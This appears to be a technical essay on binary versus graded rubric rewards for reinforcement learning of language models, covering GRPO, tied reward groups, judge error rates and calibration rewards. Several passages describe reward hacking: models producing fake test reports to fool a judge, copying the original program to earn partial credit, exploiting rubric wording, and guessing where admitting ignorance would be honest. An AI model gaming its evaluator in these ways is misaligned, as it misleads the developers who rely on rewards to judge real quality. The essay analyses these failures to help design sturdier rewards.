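A total can be highly reliable even when the rubric omits something important. If a rubric for the median function asked about names, comments, layout and lists of odd length, every judge might give the function full marks. Adding judges or repeating the evaluation would not reveal the fault with even-length lists. A judge asked for one overall rating might notice it, because the question doesn't limit what the judge considers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes listing a task's objectives separately, then measuring how well the criteria cover those objectives and how often the criteria repeat one another.

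Yes-or-no criteria also don't show how badly an output failed. *RuACT* (2026) instructs its judge to mark a criterion as present only if the output meets all of it.

Developers use weights to restore some of this information. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts first place each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then give it a weight. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) scores financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, with weights ranging from 0.08 per cent for the file type to 10.36 per cent for the accuracy of the final calculation. Weights show which criterion failed, but a result that is wrong by a cent loses as many marks as one that is wrong by a million dollars if both fail. Minor successes can also outweigh a serious failure, since a spreadsheet with a wrong final figure could still score almost 90 per cent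 unless a gate made that criterion compulsory.

### Ten verdicts or six ratings

Autorubric makes one call for each judge and criterion, so three judges and ten criteria take 30 calls, while a single overall rating takes one. The cost rises less than the number of calls, as Rao and Callison-Burch note in both papers, partly because suppliers can reuse the processing of text that the calls share. Putting several criteria into one call is cheaper still but can make the verdicts worse. In Peng and colleagues' tests on research reports, combining criteria changed accuracy little. But on the much longer records of coding agents, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points.

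A developer could also use fewer criteria and ask for a rating on each. Suppose ten yes-or-no verdicts each split the outputs in half and correlate at .3 with one another. If the evidence behind them follows bell curves, it correlates at about .45 between criteria, and five-level ratings with well-placed cutoffs would correlate at about .41. By the Spearman–Brown formula, six such ratings reach the same reliability as the ten verdicts, .81.

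The saving would be larger for criteria that most outputs pass, because a single cut-off far from the middle discards more information. There would be no saving for a criterion such as whether the program runs, which has no levels between yes and no.

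## Verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning methods that most developers now use, the model learns only from how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. When a developer uses an evaluator's reports as rewards, a reward of 0.7 therefore means little on its own.

### Learning from a group of answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains the most common of these methods, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and the evaluator gives each a reward *r*. A program then calculates each answer's advantage:

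advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the words in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each step stops one batch from changing the model too much.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the median function and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Because all eight programs answer the same prompt, subtracting the average adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. As with comparisons, it also cancels the effect of a strict judge that lowers every score by the same amount. But a stricter yes-or-no judge changes which answers pass, so its strictness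 does affect training.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The developer has paid for eight answers and eight judgments, and the model learns nothing from them. If each answer passes independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *N* binary rewards is identical is

*p*ᴺ + (1 − *p*)ᴺ

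| Pass rate | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Groups needed to get one mixed group | Reward entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 | 1.00 bits |
| 75% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 43% | 1.8 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 92% | 13 | 0.08 bits |

The figures are the same for pass rates of 25, 10 and 1 per cent. A model that improves from 50 to 99 per cent on a set of prompts therefore learns less and less from each group, while prompts far too hard for it provide no signal from the start. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. In another run, on hard competition mathematics, 70 per cent of steps had no reward and Verma nearly stopped it, but the model was learning from the remaining steps. The average reward doesn't distinguish these two cases well, so Verma recommends recording the share of groups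 with identical rewards.

Graded rewards keep more groups useful because two wrong answers can receive different scores. Adding up yes-or-no criteria has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained small models on weighted totals of true-or-false criteria, all eight answers got the same reward in only 3 to 8 per cent of groups. But in one of their settings, asking a small judge about all the criteria in one call instead of separately raised that share from 3 to 34 per cent.

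### Steering pass rates towards one half

Developers can also keep the binary reward and change the tasks. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from reward entropy, the average uncertainty about whether an answer will pass, which is greatest at a pass rate of 50 per cent. It shows that three other measures also peak there, including the number of pairs in a group that contain one success and one failure. A group of eight answers has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs if four pass, but only 7 if one or seven pass. Many developers discard groups in which all the answers pass or all fail, but that still leaves many groups with only one success or one failure.

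The Prefix Sampling method reruns groups of attempts that mostly failed or mostly succeeded, using a different starting point. If only one or two of eight attempts succeeded, the new attempts begin with the opening steps of a successful one. If six or seven succeeded, they begin with the opening steps of a failed one, and the model has to recover. A controller lengthens or shortens the reused part to keep the new pass rate near 50 per cent. Training changes only the probabilities of what the model writes after the reused part, so it doesn't reward the model for steps it didn't take this time.

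On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. Its best score was 29.5 per cent, against 27.4 per cent for the ordinary method. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268 to reach about the same level as the ordinary method. In a smaller test on mathematics, the method cut training steps by a factor of 1.92 when it adjusted both hard and easy tasks, but by a factor of only 1.13 when it adjusted the hard ones alone. Much of the waste was therefore in tasks the model already solved most of the time.

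Zhu and colleagues evaluated each model eight times but don't report results from repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be luck. They present a 50 per cent success rate as the point where binary rewards are most informative, not as the best difficulty for learning in general. A model may learn something more valuable from a task it solves one time in eight than from one it solves half the time.

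### Random errors shrink the signal

So far the verdicts have been correct. Suppose instead that the judge passes good answers with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, and that its errors are otherwise random. If a share π of the model's answers are good, the average reward is

*b* + π(*a* − *b*)

Raising π by one percentage point raises the average reward by only *a* − *b* points, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The expected difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one is also *a* − *b*, whereas with a perfect judge it would be 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this same quantity. For example, if a judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and 16 per cent of bad ones, the difference is .90 − .16 = .74.

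On average, training still moves the model in the right direction as long as *a* is greater than *b*, but it needs more answers to do so reliably. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, a judge with a gap of .74 between *a* and *b* needs about 1.8 times as many answers as a perfect judge to estimate the direction equally well, and one with a gap of .3 needs about 11 times as many. If the gap is zero, the rewards are noise, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

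Random errors do more damage when nearly all the answers are good. If a judge wrongly rejects one good answer in ten, the chance that it passes all eight answers in a group of good ones is .9⁸, or 43 per cent. In the other 57 per cent of groups, the rewards differ only because of the judge's mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives a single wrongly rejected answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were faulty. A worse judge can therefore produce fewer groups with identical rewards, so a low tie rate doesn't by itself show that a reward is informative.

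### Errors a model can exploit

Random errors average out over many answers, but training can amplify errors that depend on something the model controls. Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and 16 per cent of bad ones overall, but passes 98 per cent of bad answers that contain a fake test report. If only one answer in a thousand contains such a report, the measured error rates hardly change. But these answers earn a higher expected reward than good ones, so once the model happens to write a few, training makes them more common. The robotic hand that learned to move between the camera and the object exploited this kind of error in its evaluators' judgements.

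Repeating the judgments doesn't reveal the problem. A finer scale doesn't solve it either, since a judge fooled into answering "true" would probably also be fooled into giving a 9. The developer has to check the judge again on answers from the trained model, whose faults may differ from the original model's.

### True or false against 0 to 10

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards directly. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions that came with rubrics. Each model wrote eight answers per question. For each criterion, a judge wrote a short critique and gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The reward was the weighted total over the criteria.

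They ran the experiment with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model that took no part in training, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained models' answers on two medical and two scientific tests. These are the average scores out of 100, with the standard deviation over repeated runs:

| Model | Judge | Reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
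|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Weaker | True/false | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 26.6 ± 0.4 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 30.2 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Weaker | 0 to 10 | 13.9 ± 0.7 | 25.5 ± 1.4 | 40.0 ± 7.1 | 33.3 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Stronger | True/false | 15.8 ± 1.4 | 28.0 ± 0.5 | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 33.4 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Stronger | 0 to 10 | 16.4 ± 0.3 | 28.5 ± 0.6 | 40.2 ± 2.8 | 34.9 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3 | Weaker | True/false | 26.0 ± 0.5 | 31.3 ± 0.8 | 55.8 ± 0.6 | 51.6 ± 0.5 |
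| Qwen3 | Weaker | 0 to 10 | 25.2 ± 0.8 | 31.5 ± 0.4 | 55.5 ± 1.3 | 50.5 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3 | Stronger | True/false | 26.1 ± 0.4 | 32.1 ± 0.4 | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 52.2 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3 | Stronger | 0 to 10 | 26.9 ± 0.3 | 32.6 ± 0.5 | 58.9 ± 1.4 | 52.0 ± 1.1 |

Ratings gave the higher average in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did so in seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, by an average of 1.1 points, and in three of the eight with the weaker judge, where the average difference was 0.4 points.

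Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Only four of the ten gains and one of the six losses are larger than both of their standard deviations. If the formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 about 23 per cent of the time, and at least seven of eight about 3.5 per cent of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because each trained model took two tests. The result for the stronger judge is therefore suggestive, and the overall result could easily be due to chance. Gondara and colleagues' 66 models, trained on selected data instead of rewards, also showed a small and uncertain advantage for graded formats.

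In a further run with a 7-billion-parameter model, training with ratings scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than training with yes-or-no verdicts on three of four tests, and 1.0 point lower on the other. These figures are each model's best score at any checkpoint, reported without standard deviations, so they add little evidence.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to fewer ties. With true-or-false verdicts, 26 to 38 per cent of the pairs of answers in a group had identical rewards. Ratings lowered this share in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and in seven they also lowered the share of groups in which every answer had the same reward. Both formats added up scores on several criteria, so even the true-or-false rewards had many possible values. The experiment can't show how much a developer would lose by giving each answer a single accept-or-reject verdict, which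 would produce many more ties.

### Better rewards without better accuracy

The ratings weren't clearly more accurate than the true-or-false judgments. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' true-or-false judgments against the majority verdict of three stronger models, and their ratings against those models' average score. A rating one point from the reference counted as 90 per cent right. On this measure, the stronger judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, even though its ratings gave the more consistent training gains. The weaker judge was more accurate with ratings in three of the four.

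A judge can be inaccurate on single answers and still provide a useful reward. If it gives two poor answers a 2 and a 3 when both deserve a 4, the scores are wrong, but training can still use them to favour the better answer as long as the order is right. Verdicts of "false" on both answers would be correct but would leave training with no way to rank them. The two accuracy figures also measure different things, since a verdict is either right or wrong while a rating can be 90 per cent right.

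The same difference affects the finding that ratings were more stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated each judgment five times, ratings agreed more closely than verdicts did in seven of eight settings. But their measure counts a change in rating from 6 to 7 as a tenth as large as a change in verdict from true to false, which may explain some of the extra stability.

### Critiques before and after the verdict

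Zhang and colleagues also varied where the judge wrote its critique, while keeping the true-or-false format. Giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards produced the best or joint best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. Writing the critique first did so in three, as did leaving it out.

With the weaker judge, models trained on verdict-first judgments scored an average of 1.8 points higher than those trained on critique-first ones, but with the stronger judge the average difference was less than 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base a wrong verdict on it.

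That explanation can't account for the whole pattern. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so asking for one should affect verdicts only through the wording of the instructions. Yet with the weaker judge, the verdict-then-critique models scored about 1.0 point higher on average than the verdict-only ones. Either telling the judge that it will have to explain itself changes its verdicts, or differences of a point arise for reasons unrelated to the critique. The average advantage of ratings with the stronger judge was also about one point, which is another reason to treat that advantage cautiously.

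Critique-first judgments had one clear drawback. In seven of eight settings, their critiques supported the verdict less often than critiques written after it, as judged by a separate model. Verdict-first judgments were more lenient, accepting more of the criteria that answers met and more of those they didn't.

A critique can also describe what the model should change, which a reward can't. In a test without training, a judge chose up to three improvements from a list of eight and wrote feedback, and the model revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Part of that gain came from the judge having seen the rubric, which the model never saw.

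### A continuous reward cut into pass or fail

A judge's ratings contain errors, so the comparison above mixes the loss from yes-or-no verdicts with the noise in graded ratings. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which a program measures quality exactly. A model draws a box around an object in a photograph, and its reward is the area its box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. This overlap is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a complete miss.

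The researchers trained one model on the overlap itself and two others on pass-or-fail versions, with the cut-off at 0.5 and 0.75. They used the same training method throughout, in the form that suits each kind of reward, and kept all other settings the same. They then counted how many boxes reached each level of overlap:

| Reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
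| Continuous | about 78% | about 63% | about 39% |
| Pass or fail at 0.75 | about 78% | about 63% | 24% |
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | about 78% | 30% | 2% |

The binary reward was the same for every box that passed, so it didn't train the model to improve those boxes further. The model trained with a cut-off of 0.5 produced as many acceptable boxes as the others but almost no excellent ones. Letting the model draw more boxes per photograph during training didn't fix this.

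However, the binary rewards worked as well as the continuous reward up to their own cut-offs. The model trained with a cut-off of 0.75 matched the one trained with the continuous reward on both easier tests. A developer who knows what level is good enough and has no use for anything better would have lost nothing by using a verdict. The experiment also favours the continuous reward more than most tasks would, because a program calculates the overlap without error. An AI judge asked how good a box looks might not reliably tell an overlap of 0.85 from one of 0.95.

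The way training uses a graded reward also matters. The average reward of a model can be written as an area:

average reward = ∫₀¹ P(*r* > τ) dτ

τ is a cut-off, and P(*r* > τ) is the chance that an answer's reward exceeds it. A continuous reward is thus equivalent to the average of pass-or-fail tests at every possible cut-off. Ordinary training gives equal weight to an improvement at any cut-off. Tail-Likelihood RL averages the logarithm of P instead, which gives more weight to high cut-offs that the model rarely reaches. On the image task, Tail-Likelihood RL did better with 16 attempts per photograph than GRPO did with 1,024, although both received the same continuous reward. Keeping the graded information is of limited use if the training method gives little weight to the best answers.

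### Where binary rewards did better

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, found the opposite when training a model to draw pictures from descriptions. For each description, the AI model o4-mini wrote ten criteria, such as "exactly one cat is shown", and marked each picture 1 or 0 on every criterion. The reward was the average mark. The trained model scored 84.7 per cent on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. When trained with continuous marks, it scored 81.7 per cent.

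More than half of that 3-point gap comes from one of GenEval's six categories, which checks whether each object has its own requested colour. In that category, binary marks led 76.5 per cent to 67.3. Feng and colleagues give no standard deviation, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs. They think binary marks work better where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as with counting objects, and that finer marks can help with subtler qualities such as shades of colour.

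This fits the theory, because a picture either contains exactly one cat or it doesn't, and a mark of 0.6 for that criterion can only express the judge's doubt or add noise. People agreed with o4-mini's judgments in 94.8 per cent of the cases that Feng and colleagues checked, so a finer mark could have added little information. Adding up ten marks also avoids many of the ties that a single verdict would cause.

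StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch from three-level to two-level verdicts. StepFun's AI judge first marked each criterion for a research report as fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. StepFun found that AI judges agreed less with one another and with human experts about "partially satisfied", so it removed that level. It then counted partially satisfied criteria as not satisfied if they described desirable features, and as fully satisfied if they described undesirable ones, so that even a partial fault counted against the report.

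Disagreement about a middle level is a weak reason to remove it, although StepFun expected the change to give clearer and more stable rewards. Evaluators disagree most about outputs near the cut point between two levels, and merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" removes only one of the middle level's two cut points. Two judges who choose "partially" and "not" for the same report now give it the same reward instead of differing by 0.5, but two who choose "fully" and "partially" now differ by 1 instead of 0.5. The change therefore reduces noise only if most of the disagreement is between the two merged levels. The reward also no longer reflects any real difference between a half-finished report and a useless one.

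A strict binary reward can also reduce hallucination (invented facts). *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no contradictions, and 0 otherwise. This reduced hallucination more than continuous rewards did, and the trained models kept their other skills better. One reason might be that a model can raise some continuous rewards without fixing its errors. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, and adding ten obviously true claims raises the score to 0.9. The binary reward stays at 0 until the model corrects or removes both false claims.

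### Why graded rewards can be easier to game

Verma advises using graded rewards to avoid identical groups, but warns that a reward with a range gives a model more ways to raise its score without improving its answers. This is partly because of how advantages are calculated. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong. A yes-or-no judge gives each of them 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. A judge rating from 0 to 10 might give four of them a 2 and the other four a 3 for sounding more confident. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these ratings into advantages of −1 and +1. A yes-or-no judge would produce the same advantages for a group with four right answers and four wrong ones, so training reinforces confident wording as strongly as it would have reinforced correctness.

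With a binary verdict, sounding confident raises an answer's reward only if it moves the answer over the cut-off. This protects answers far from the cut-off, but for those close to it, a small bias can change the reward from 0 to 1. With a graded judge, small biases can affect the reward for any answer. A developer using graded ratings can reduce this problem by subtracting the average rating without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a one-point difference in rating remains a small difference in reward.

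Partial credit can also teach a model to give safe but useless answers. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to rewrite slow programs to run faster. A wrong program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of the attempts were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. When trained with GRPO or a similar method, RLOO, the model learned to copy the original. More than 98 per cent of its programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With Tail-Likelihood RL, which gives more weight to rare high rewards, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

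A binary reward for programs that are both correct and faster would have given no credit for copying. But if every program had the same 2.1 per cent chance of success, only 29 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success at the start of training, and the model would have learned nothing from the rest. The developer has to choose between a reward that starts training quickly and one that credits only the intended result. A possible compromise is to give partial credit only for steps that require real progress.

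Models can game rubrics in either format. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this as overfitting, in which the model learns the wording of one rubric instead of the quality the rubric was meant to measure. The survey's reward formula allows averaging over several rubrics for the same prompt, which would make it harder for a model to exploit a gap in any one of them.

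### Why right or wrong rewards guessing

Suppose a model answers factual questions and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so the model should guess even when *p* is 1 per cent. In a group of eight answers where seven are "I don't know" and one is a lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest answer gets −0.38.

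The problem comes from treating a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance alike. If a wrong answer costs *c* points instead of 0, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, the model should answer when it has a better than even chance of being right, and with *c* = 3, when its chance is above 75 per cent. This scheme needs three possible rewards. A binary reward can also avoid favouring guesses if it fails only false statements, as the hallucination check does, because "I don't know" then passes. But the model could earn the full reward by refusing every question, unless something counteracts this, such as a penalty for moving far from the original model.

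Scoring right and wrong also gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 60 or 99 per cent sure, and a wrong one earns 0 either way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to give a confidence *s* with its answer and subtract the Brier score of that confidence:

reward = *y* − (*s* − *y*)²

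Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *p*)*s*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *s* is 2(*p* − *s*), so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 with a stated confidence of 30 per cent and −0.27 with a stated confidence of 90 per cent.

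In tests on factual and mathematical questions, Damani and colleagues found that this reward greatly improved calibration with no loss of accuracy. The evaluator still gives only a right-or-wrong verdict, because the graded part of the reward comes from the confidence stated by the model being trained. Eight right answers that would otherwise tie can therefore earn different rewards if the model states a different confidence for each.

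The method depends on the verdicts being right. If the judge passes good answers with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, the model does best by stating the probability that the judge will accept its answer:

*s* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

With the judge from the earlier example, which passes 90 per cent of good answers and 16 per cent of bad ones, a model would learn to state a confidence of 16 per cent when it is certain to be wrong and 90 per cent when it is certain to be right. A developer who has measured *a* and *b* can reverse the formula to recover *p*, provided the judge's errors are random. If the model has learned to fool the judge, its stated confidence will be high on the answers that do so.
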